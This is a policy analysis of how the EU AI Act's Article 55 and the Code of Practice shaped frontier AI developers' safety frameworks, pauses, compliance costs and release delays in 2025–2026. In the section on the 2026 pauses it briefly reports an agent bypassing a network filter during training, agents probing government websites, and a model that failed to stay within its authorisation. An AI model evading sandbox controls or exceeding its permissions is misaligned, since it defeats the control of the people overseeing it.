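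Customers probably prompted some security measures. OpenAI's framework cites ISO 27001, a security standard, and SOC 2, a type of audit. Both are much older than the Code, and business customers commonly ask software suppliers about them. Companies have also invited outside scrutiny that EU rules did not require. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new weaknesses. They also report that OpenAI and Anthropic let British and American government testers attack unreleased versions of their filters, then used the results to strengthen the filters.

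The Code therefore probably explains why some companies now write about manipulation and estimate probabilities of harm. Most of the other new paperwork is due to both the Code and California law. Other causes would be enough to explain what is publicly known about testing and security.

### The pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. Stopping work is a much bigger change than writing a new document, so it matters whether EU law was part of the reason.

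After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

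OpenAI went further after an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. It stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

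A few days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This is the decision that looks most like the fourth degree of constraint, in which a company holds back a model it would otherwise have released. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

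EU law isn't among the reasons given in any of these accounts. The companies cited incidents and test results that would have alarmed a developer even in a country with no AI law. If an EU rule had been the obstacle, one would expect GPT-6.1 Astra to have been shelved only in Europe, but it was shelved outside Europe too. Several of the pauses affected training, which the Act may not cover. Meta, which had not signed the Code, also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, as Mark Zuckerberg said in September.

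The pauses also went beyond what the companies had promised. The Future of Life Institute noted that in the first half of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if rivals in several countries stopped too. In August, OpenAI stopped part of its training without waiting for rivals to do the same. An attack by its own agents seems to have led it to do more than its pledges or the law had.

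The law could still have made it harder to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In May OpenAI had published a commitment not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceeded acceptable levels, and releasing Astra just after it failed internal tests could have broken that commitment. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that is a trivial sum for OpenAI, and Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. The Commission can impose much larger fines, and the failed tests would have given the Commission the kind of evidence it needs. Anyone at OpenAI who opposed the release could have raised these legal risks with the company's lawyers, but no public account suggests that anyone had to.

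## Can EU rules stop companies from weakening their own safety commitments?

Supporters of the EU rules argue that Article 55 and the Code of Practice set a legal minimum that companies can't rewrite. A company can still weaken its own safety framework when a rival gets ahead, but only down to what the law requires.

In December 2025, Anthropic said California's SB 53 turned existing good practice into a duty, so that developers couldn't quietly abandon it as models improved or competition grew. The EU rules cover much of what SB 53 covers, so the same argument should apply to them.

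Two months later, Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its voluntary policy. In April 2025, OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival behaved less carefully. If EU law does set a minimum standard, it should have limited what these changes allow the two companies to do.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or release a model capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

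In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It will keep its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, whatever other companies do. But it says it can't commit to acting alone on the industry recommendations, which now include most of the stronger safeguards for future models.

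Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over its rivals, and that promise lasts only as long as the lead does. The second is when all its rivals can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

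Anthropic's main reason is that one company can't make the industry safe by stopping. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It also said governments had been slow to act, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible without their help.

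Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that would have let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had already thought a pause was unlikely, and they stress that Anthropic hasn't lowered any existing safeguard.

Anthropic did, however, remove a threshold that its models were approaching. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that level, but that it was getting harder to be sure. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy kept only a higher threshold for AI research and dropped the commitment to write the case. Anthropic now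 publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which may include some of what the written case would have covered.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July, when it issued version 3.4. Not all of these revisions loosened it. One let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. But five versions in under five months show how easily a company can change a voluntary policy.

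### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions. It would first:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
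- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI isn't known to have used it.

The April 2025 framework appears to have still been in force in summer 2026. OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, and in August it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). That version could keep, narrow or drop the clause.

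OpenAI's voluntary safety document makes an exception for competition, but its Frontier Governance Framework, the legal document it wrote for regulators in May 2026, does not. In the Framework, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards.

### What the Code requires when a framework changes

A signatory of the Code must keep its safety framework up to date and at least state of the art. Each new version must include a changelog that explains how and why the company changed the framework (Samwald et al.). The five-day deadline for sending the framework to the AI Office also applies to each update (Kyrychenko et al.). The company can't wait for the yearly reassessment if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

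None of this prevents a company from making its framework more permissive. It could meet the requirement to explain the change by writing in the changelog that it now accepts more cyber risk because its rivals do. The harder requirement is that the new criteria must still keep systemic risk acceptable, and that the company must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

| Rule in the Code | Anthropic's version 3.0 | OpenAI's clause |
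|---|---|---|
| Explain each change | Applies to the compliance framework, not to the voluntary policy | OpenAI wrote the clause before the Code existed |
| Send the AI Office the new version | Same | Applies only if the framework that OpenAI gave the Office contains the clause |
| Don't proceed while risk is unacceptable | Depends on what Anthropic releases | OpenAI could breach this rule by using the clause |
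| Keep the framework at least state of the art | Public documents don't settle it | Public documents don't settle it |

As far as outsiders can tell, the Code permits Anthropic's change because Anthropic relies on a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements. A company can shorten a voluntary policy without changing the document that the Code covers.

The Code's commitments, however, began to apply in August 2025, four months before Anthropic published its compliance framework. Only Anthropic and the AI Office know whether Anthropic gave the Office its Responsible Scaling Policy in the meantime. If it did, switching to the compliance framework was itself a change that Anthropic had to explain.

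The Code doesn't forbid OpenAI from keeping its clause in a voluntary document. Whether OpenAI could use the clause for a model on sale in the EU depends on how the Code treats risks that rivals have already created.

### Does a rival's risk count?

Suppose OpenAI had decided to accept at most a 0.5 per cent yearly chance that someone uses its model to cause a catastrophe. A rival then releases a model with almost no safeguards, which creates a 2 per cent chance. If OpenAI relaxed its own safeguards in response, its model alone would create a 1 per cent chance. But most people who would misuse OpenAI's model could use the rival's instead, so the total chance would rise only from 2 to 2.1 per cent.

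OpenAI could argue that this satisfies its clause because the overall risk barely rises and its model is still safer than the rival's. But the model on its own is twice as dangerous as OpenAI's limit allows.

Commitment 1 of the Code, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a company to ensure that the risks "stemming from" its models are acceptable. The natural reading is that the 1 per cent counts, and OpenAI is not allowed to release the model. The Code's rules on risk tiers support this reading, because a company must define the tiers by what its model can do, and a rival's release doesn't make that model less capable.

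OpenAI could reply that only the extra 0.1 per cent stems from its model, since the rest of the danger would exist anyway. The drafters accepted similar reasoning when they exempted a model from the Code's security rules if a more capable one is already free to download. But they included no such exception for the decision to release a model, so the AI Office would probably have the better argument, though no court has ruled on it.

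The same question arises for Anthropic. Version 3.0 of its voluntary policy allows it to go ahead with a model partly because other companies' models pose similar risks, provided that its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust explicitly approve. But if the model's own risks exceeded the criteria in Anthropic's compliance framework, going ahead would still break its commitment under the Code.

### What the legal documents have kept

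The best evidence that EU rules set a floor is that Anthropic's legal compliance framework covers radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyber operations, which version 3.0 of its voluntary document no longer covers. Anthropic had been assessing cyber operations without setting a formal threshold before it removed them from the voluntary document.

Anthropic's compliance framework has also expanded. The company didn't mention harmful manipulation when it described the framework in December 2025, but by July 2026 it listed manipulation among the risks covered. The Code is probably the reason, since it requires developers to address manipulation and SB 53 doesn't mention it.

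A company can cover a risk without treating it strictly, because it also decides how much of that risk to accept. Some of what Anthropic gave up also went beyond what the EU rules require. Under its old policy, the later safety levels would have included protection against hackers working for governments, which Anthropic now only recommends to the industry.

The Code requires every signatory to defend against a list of attackers, all weaker than foreign intelligence services. AI Frontiers explained that a signatory must also defend against any other attackers it expects. The AI Office could therefore argue that a company whose models interest foreign intelligence services must prepare for them, but it would have to win that argument separately for each company.

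### How the floor could give way

The simplest way for a company to weaken its commitments is to change its own thresholds. CSET expected the rule that companies must set their criteria in advance to prevent this, but a company can still change them shortly before a release. Anthropic's change to its research threshold illustrates how this might happen. The company found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached the threshold, and then removed it. If Anthropic made such a change in its compliance framework, the AI Office could compare the two versions and ask whether the new model had prompted the change.

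The Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only when necessary, so the public might not learn from them that a company has weakened its commitments. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with reasons, within 30 days. That promise matches a requirement in California's SB 53, which therefore does more than the Code to stop companies from quietly abandoning commitments.

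A strict duty can also make companies less honest about risk. Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The Code creates the same incentive and adds the prospect of a fine. Anthropic now promises to admit in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it goes ahead. The Commission could use this as evidence that Anthropic had released a model with unacceptable risks, so the company's lawyers might prefer milder wording. External evaluators reduce this problem, because their results don't depend on how the company describes them.

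A signatory can also leave the Code. It would still have to comply with Article 55 in some other way, but it would no longer be explicitly committed to stopping when it finds a risk unacceptable. A company that left just after relaxing its framework would attract attention. If several companies left together, the Commission would find it harder to treat the Code as the normal way to comply.

The Commission could instead change the Code. When the Commission published the text, the chairs of the Safety and Security chapter asked it in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu to present a mechanism for regular reviews and updates, so that the rules would keep up with the technology. But a revision could also loosen the rules. Article 55 would limit how much, though it is worded so generally that a much weaker Code might still fit it.

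Finally, the state of the art could fall if all the companies weaken their safeguards together. Many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that these companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding anything like its Risk Reports. A company with weak safeguards could then point out that no other company's were stronger.

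The Code offers some protection because it defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. If researchers have published a better test or filter, it remains available even if every developer stops using it. This protection is weaker for a promise to pause, because no body of research establishes how long a company should wait or how much risk justifies waiting. Following the Code's headings also isn't enough to reach the state of the art. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) follows the Code closely, but METR did not believe it met that standard.

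### Did the AI Office object?

The AI Office isn't known to have objected to either change. It couldn't have acted formally on either at the time, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Office could have asked Anthropic about version 3.0 informally, and may have done so.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand both companies' frameworks, including the changelogs and the reasons for each change. Its November questions about changes to risk assessment should oblige OpenAI to describe any relevant changes to its Preparedness Framework.

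The Commission could order Anthropic to restore its promise to pause only if it showed that Article 55 required a promise of that kind. The fact that Anthropic had once made the promise would not be enough. The Commission could also make such a promise binding if Anthropic offered it as a commitment under Article 93.

Anthropic has meanwhile delayed training and paused releases without any such obligation. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company that drops a promise to pause may therefore still pause, but it can also resume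 whenever it likes.

Anthropic's chief executive has since called for stricter laws than the EU's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but proposes legislation to control its pace. Mathur reports that under this plan, regulators could block a release, or even a company's internal training and use of a model, if they considered the risks unacceptable. A company could then rewrite its own criteria without changing the standard its model had to meet.

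## Are the rules disproportionate?

Anthropic's chief executive wants stricter laws than the EU's, but much of the technology industry says the EU's are already too burdensome. It makes four claims: compliance costs too much, the compute threshold covers the wrong models, Europeans get new models late, and the Code of Practice goes beyond the AI Act. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

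### Why Meta refused to sign

On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign the Code. His reasons, quoted by Euronews, were that it created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said that Meta shared other businesses' concerns about this over-reach, according to a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

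The refusal was unsurprising, since Kaplan had said in February 2025 that Europe's action against American technology companies was pushing the continent "to the sidelines" (Kroet, *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*, 2025). Meta's *Joel Kaplan on EU Regulation and Innovation* (2025) calls the EU's approach "overbearing" and recommends open-source AI as the way for Europe to catch up.

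In his short statement, Kaplan didn't say which measures he thought went too far. Meta could have signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as xAI did, so dislike of the copyright rules doesn't fully explain why it refused to sign.

Meta could make a stronger argument about open models. The Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models, as Constantin (2026) explained in September in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. A month later, in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, Constantin (2026) wrote that publishing the weights of Meta's latest model, Muse Wonder, would decide the company's duties under the Act, but that is true only if Muse Wonder is not a systemic-risk model. An open developer at the frontier therefore has the same duties as a closed one. It has fewer ways to fulfil them after release, because it can't recall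 a model that anyone can download and has little idea how people use it. Whether that is unfair depends on how dangerous the model is, since a developer that can't withdraw a dangerous model arguably has more reason to test it first.

### What other companies object to

The most specific complaint comes from CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, which issued the statement *AI Act* (2025) on the day the Commission published the Code. The statement calls the safety measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate" and gives external evaluations as an example. The other three measures it objects to concern copyright, not frontier safety: a procedure for handling complaints, requirements for search engines, and a vague process for developing new ways to opt out of AI training.

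Trade secrets are another concern. CCIA Europe (2024) warned that the second draft would put confidential information at risk and even threaten the security of AI models. This concern is serious because Model Reports describe what a model can do and how its developer protects it. The AI Office collects these reports from several companies, so a spy who got into its files would learn a lot. The Act requires officials to keep the information confidential, but that doesn't guarantee that their computers are secure.

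Google signed the Code with similar reservations. Its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* raises concerns about exposed trade secrets, departures from EU copyright law and "steps that slow approvals". Article 55 does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model, so the last concern would come true only if the AI Office used its questions to delay releases informally.

European companies mostly worry about falling behind. Dawn (2025) reported that nearly 50 of them, including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, called in July 2025 for a two-year pause because they thought the EU's complex rules endangered its ambitions in AI. Most of these companies use AI models but don't build large ones. Article 55 doesn't apply to companies that only use models, but they would lose out if it kept the best models away from Europe. BDI's *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within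 the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* makes a similar argument for German industry, which feared that costly reporting under the draft Code would discourage investment.

Google forecasts that AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to Europe's economy by 2034. If the rules reduced that gain by 1 per cent, Europe would lose €14 billion a year, far more than developers are likely to spend on compliance. But Google doesn't estimate how much the rules would reduce the gain, and it has reason to be optimistic about AI's benefits because it sells AI.

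### What compliance costs

There appears to be no public estimate of how much money or staff time a developer needs to follow the Safety and Security chapter. Industry associations have called the costs high without giving figures. Agence Europe's *Future General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports, for instance, that the European Tech Alliance asked for lower compliance costs.

A rough calculation can indicate which developers would find compliance expensive. Suppose a developer spends €400,000 a year, including overheads, on each of 50 compliance staff, and another €10 million on outside evaluators, lawyers and computing for tests. The total is €30 million a year. All of these numbers are guesses, and the developer would do some of the work even without the law.

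A training run at the threshold of 10^25 operations might use 10,000 chips for 29 days, or about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $14 million, or about €12 million. A run a hundred times as large would cost about €1.2 billion at the same price. These figures understate the full cost of a model because they leave out salaries, research and failed experiments.

The same €30 million is therefore 2.5 per cent of the cost of the larger training run but two and a half times the cost of the smaller one. It would be about 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 turnover of roughly €11.4 billion, and more than 6 per cent of Mistral's turnover, which was probably below €500 million. The cost is trivial for the biggest developers but could be a burden for a company that has only just crossed the threshold.

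The Code allows small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps to comply in simplified ways, and may exempt them from some of the reporting. Small mid-caps generally have fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of up to €150 million. A developer with a turnover of €300 million gets no relief of this kind, although €30 million would be a tenth of its turnover. The exception from external evaluation for similarly safe models should also help developers well behind the frontier.

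Delaying a release could cost a developer more than the staff it needs to comply. If it had to hold a finished model for the four weeks of testing that the Code suggests, and lost a tenth of its revenue each day, the delay would cost it 2.8 days' revenue. For OpenAI in 2025 that would have been about €87 million, nearly three times the guess for what a year's compliance costs. But testers can do much of their work before training is finished, and a careful developer would spend some weeks testing anyway.

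### Does the threshold catch the right models?

The presumption of systemic risk at 10^25 operations covered about 33 models in July 2025, according to Prović. The Code's drafters wanted the safety rules to apply to between five and 15 providers at any time. Because a provider can have several models, these figures don't necessarily show the mismatch that Prović sees. If 11 providers had three models each, the number of providers would be within the drafters' range.

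The criticism will become stronger as computing gets cheaper. Many companies can already afford a training run at the threshold, while the frontier keeps moving up. GPT-4, which is over the threshold, was among the best models in 2023 and is now far behind. A company that released a model of that quality today would still have to write a safety framework and a Model Report for it, unless it persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk.

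The threshold can also miss dangerous models. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, a method called distillation, and so pass on some of the larger model's abilities. Constantin notes that Meta has released the weights of a distilled model with 30 billion parameters. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, a model of that size reaches the threshold only after training on about 56 trillion tokens:

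10^25 ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^10) ≈ 5.6 × 10^13

Few small models train on so much text. The estimate leaves out the computation used for the larger model, some of which may count towards the total if it produced the smaller model's training data. Even so, a developer might be able to transfer considerable skill, in hacking for example, to a small model and stay below 10^25 floating-point operations. A model that only designs proteins could also be dangerous, but it isn't a general-purpose model, so this chapter of the Act doesn't apply to it at any size.

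The Commission can correct both errors, by raising the threshold or by designating a smaller model. But officials must notice a smaller model before they can designate it, and they receive no automatic notification of models below the threshold. Training compute has an advantage over capability tests as a first filter, because a company can estimate it before the model exists.

### Do Europeans get models late?

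Language models sometimes arrive late in the EU or not at all, but there is little evidence that Article 55 is the reason. The best data come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 report by the research organisation GovAI. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 per cent arrived later in the EU than in the United States or not at all, compared with 7 per cent in the UK.

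That makes about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. The researchers counted 68 cases across both and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation, above all data-protection law and its limits on training with personal data. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the cases.

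Meta delayed or withheld releases most often, about 26 per cent of them in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. Its problems in the EU began well before the Code. In June 2024 the Irish data-protection regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta held back its assistant, saying that without local data it could offer only "a second-rate experience", according to TRT World's *Ireland forces Meta to halt AI model launch in Europe*. Engadget's *Meta AI is coming to Europe this week* reported that the assistant reached the EU the following year with limited, mostly text-based features.

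The researchers inferred causes from public sources, and a company that dislikes a law has a motive to blame it for a delay. Their data also end in May 2026, more than two months before the Commission could enforce the duties. Figueiredo (2026) reports their warning that enforcement could create new barriers. Still, delays had become rarer over time, and the researchers found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026, when Article 55 had already been in force for most of a year. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), John Lidiard, one of the researchers, says policymakers should take such delays into account when they design AI rules.

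In autumn 2026 the complaint returned in a new form. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) reported in October that three new AI assistants were on sale in the United States but largely missing from the EU: Apple's revamped Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Here are the best-known cases, old and new:

| Product | What happened | Main explanation | Evidence that Article 55 was the cause |
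|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI assistant | Held back in 2024, launched in 2025 | Data protection | None; the duty did not yet apply |
| A new ChatGPT feature | Reached the EU late, in October 2024 | Unclear; the press blamed the Act's ban on inferring emotions | None; the ban is in Article 5 |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Not available in the EU at its September 2026 launch | Digital Markets Act, according to Apple | None |
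| Mythos | Reached the EU's cybersecurity agency in September 2026 | Anthropic's limits on access, slow negotiations and American restrictions | None |
| Muse and dots | Largely missing from the EU in October 2026 | Not established | None published, but possible |

The ChatGPT case involved the AI Act, but not its rules for models. Taylor Wessing (2024) pointed out that the ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and education, so it was doubtful that the ban applied to the feature.

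Apple attributes its decision to withhold Siri AI from iPhones in the EU to the Digital Markets Act, which it says would force it to give rival AI systems almost unlimited access to people's devices. A Commission spokesperson answered that the decision was Apple's alone. iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá* reports both positions and adds that EU customers can use Siri AI on Macs. The AI Act applies to Macs as much as to iPhones, so it can't explain why Siri AI is available on only one of them. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* mentions the AI Act's transparency rules in discussing the dispute, but those are separate from the Act's safety duties.

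Muse and dots are harder to explain. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank, told Marketplace that strict EU technology laws were behind the delays, and Marketplace listed rules on data protection, interoperability and AI. But Muse was also late to reach the UK, arriving on 24 November, about two months after its American launch (Clifton, 2026, *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK*). The UK has no AI Act, so at least some of the wait probably had another cause.

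It would help to know whether the models behind these assistants were already on sale in the EU. If European developers can buy access to a model, its provider already has to comply with Article 55, and withholding an assistant built on it doesn't remove that duty. Claude 3 Opus, the top-ranked model when it came out in 2024, is a precedent. Software developers in the EU could use the model from the first day, but EU customers waited 71 days for the web app.

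The GovAI researchers suggest that American national security concerns could now limit European access to the most advanced models more than EU regulation does.

### Does the Code exceed the Act?

The Code goes beyond the Act's wording in places, as Meta and CCIA Europe say, but it can't legally impose anything. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes the Code's description of itself as guidance that helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". A company that dislikes a measure can refuse to sign and comply with the Act in some other way.

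That answer is right, but it leaves out that the Commission uses the Code as a benchmark even for companies that haven't signed it. A measure that isn't in the Act can still become something that every company has to discuss. The objections therefore need an answer on the text:

| Disputed measure | What the Act says | Strength of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing, and Recital 114 accepts internal or external testing | Fairly strong on the wording, weaker if a company's own tests fall short of the state of the art |
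| Complaints procedure for copyright holders | Article 53 requires a copyright policy but mentions no complaints procedure | Fairly strong, but the measure is cheap |
| Protecting sites that opt out of AI training from losing their place in search results | Article 53 doesn't mention search engines | Strong, but it affects only companies that run one |
| Helping to develop new ways to opt out | Article 53 requires companies to respect opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology where needed | Moderate, because respecting opt-outs requires some way to recognise them |

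External evaluation is the only one of these that matters much for safety, and part of the industry has come to support it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for third-party evaluators. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observed that Europe had already put much of what Amodei wanted into law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators in the company. Outside testing is difficult to call disproportionate when two leading developers have offered something more intrusive. However, they may have changed their minds because of the summer's break-ins, and a smaller company might find the same arrangement much harder to afford.

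CCIA Europe also argued that signing puts companies at a disadvantage compared with those that refuse. The European Commission says signing is an advantage, because signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. They also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, where they can discuss how to apply the Code. Meta refused to sign, and by early December 2026 the Commission had announced no action against it under the AI Act, so any disadvantage of refusing wasn't yet visible from outside.

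### Too heavy and too weak at once

Critics who call the rules too weak and those who call them too heavy are often measuring different things. Compliance costs depend mostly on how many tests a company must run and how many documents it must write, while how much the rules constrain releases depends mostly on how much risk the company may accept. A developer could spend €30 million a year on frameworks, reports and audits and still release every model on schedule, because it wrote acceptance criteria that its models would meet.

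The usual reply to industry complaints is that the Code mostly consists of practices that leading developers were already following. To the extent that this is true, they spend little to comply, but the Code also changes little. A less advanced company without a safety team has to build one, and spends the most to comply with rules that the drafters wrote with more dangerous models in mind.

Vague wording adds to both problems. The Code sets no minimum safety margin, so a bold company can choose a small one, while a cautious company may pay lawyers and run extra tests to guard against objections that are never raised. Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty and safety campaigners' complaint that acceptable risk is undefined are partly about the same wording.

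The EU could therefore make the rules lighter for companies well behind the frontier and stricter for those at it. It could raise the compute threshold so that fewer models need the full set of documents, which would save the first group money, while watching for dangerous models below the threshold. For the models still covered, the AI Office could publish guidance on the smallest safety margin it would consider adequate. Frontier companies would then have less freedom to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Large developers now ask for legal certainty, but they might not welcome it in this form.

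## Has political pressure weakened or delayed the rules?

Companies that found the AI Act too burdensome asked the EU to postpone it, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It did not change the dates for frontier developers' duties. Political pressure could still affect how the Commission enforces those duties, but there is little public evidence that it has.

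### The campaign of 2025

In July 2025, nearly 50 European companies called for a two-year pause in the rules for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. Mistral, which builds general-purpose models, was one of them, although it also signed the Code of Practice. Some governments wanted a delay too. In June, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called the rules confusing and objected that they would take effect before common technical standards existed.

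The Commission publicly refused on 4 July to postpone the duties for models, and they began on 2 August. It could have cited the late Code as a reason for delay, since the Code missed its 2 May deadline and came out only 23 days before the duties began. But the Commission did promise the Code's signatories a year of leniency, which gave developers some of what they would have gained from a delay.

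For high-risk systems, the refusal lasted four and a half months.

### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger package on digital rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 (European Parliament, 2026), but its negotiators and those of the member states failed to agree in April (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the failure to a dispute over how the Act should treat products that already have their own EU safety laws, so the dispute was not about frontier models.

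The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council, where member states' governments vote, approved it on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

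| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
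| Duties for providers of general-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Deadline for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

The text of the Act confirms the last three rows. The Omnibus replaced points (a) and (c) of Article 113, which sets the starting dates, and added a point (d). It didn't change point (b), under which the duties for model providers start in August 2025 but the fines don't. It also didn't change the paragraph of Article 111 that gives older models until August 2027 to comply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* likewise concludes that the Omnibus doesn't suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

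The European Union said it postponed the high-risk duties mainly because the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Neither reason applies to frontier developers, because they can follow the Code instead and the Commission supervises them.

One amendment does loosen the framework around the Code. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption of conformity. The legal effect of such approval was unclear, but the Commission might have used it to press Meta and other companies that hadn't signed. The practical loss is small, because the Commission had never used the power for the Code and can still write common rules for Article 55 if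 the AI Office finds the Code inadequate.

### New powers over ChatGPT, but not over the model behind it

The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Office is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes both the product and the models behind it. The rule also applies when one company makes the model and another in the same group makes the system. National authorities remain responsible for some systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, law enforcement, banking and the courts.

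The original Act already let the Office supervise systems that a provider built on its own model. The Omnibus made that role exclusive and spelled out the Office's powers. Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff, though national law may require a judge's permission first. They can order the company to preserve documents, and they can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover.

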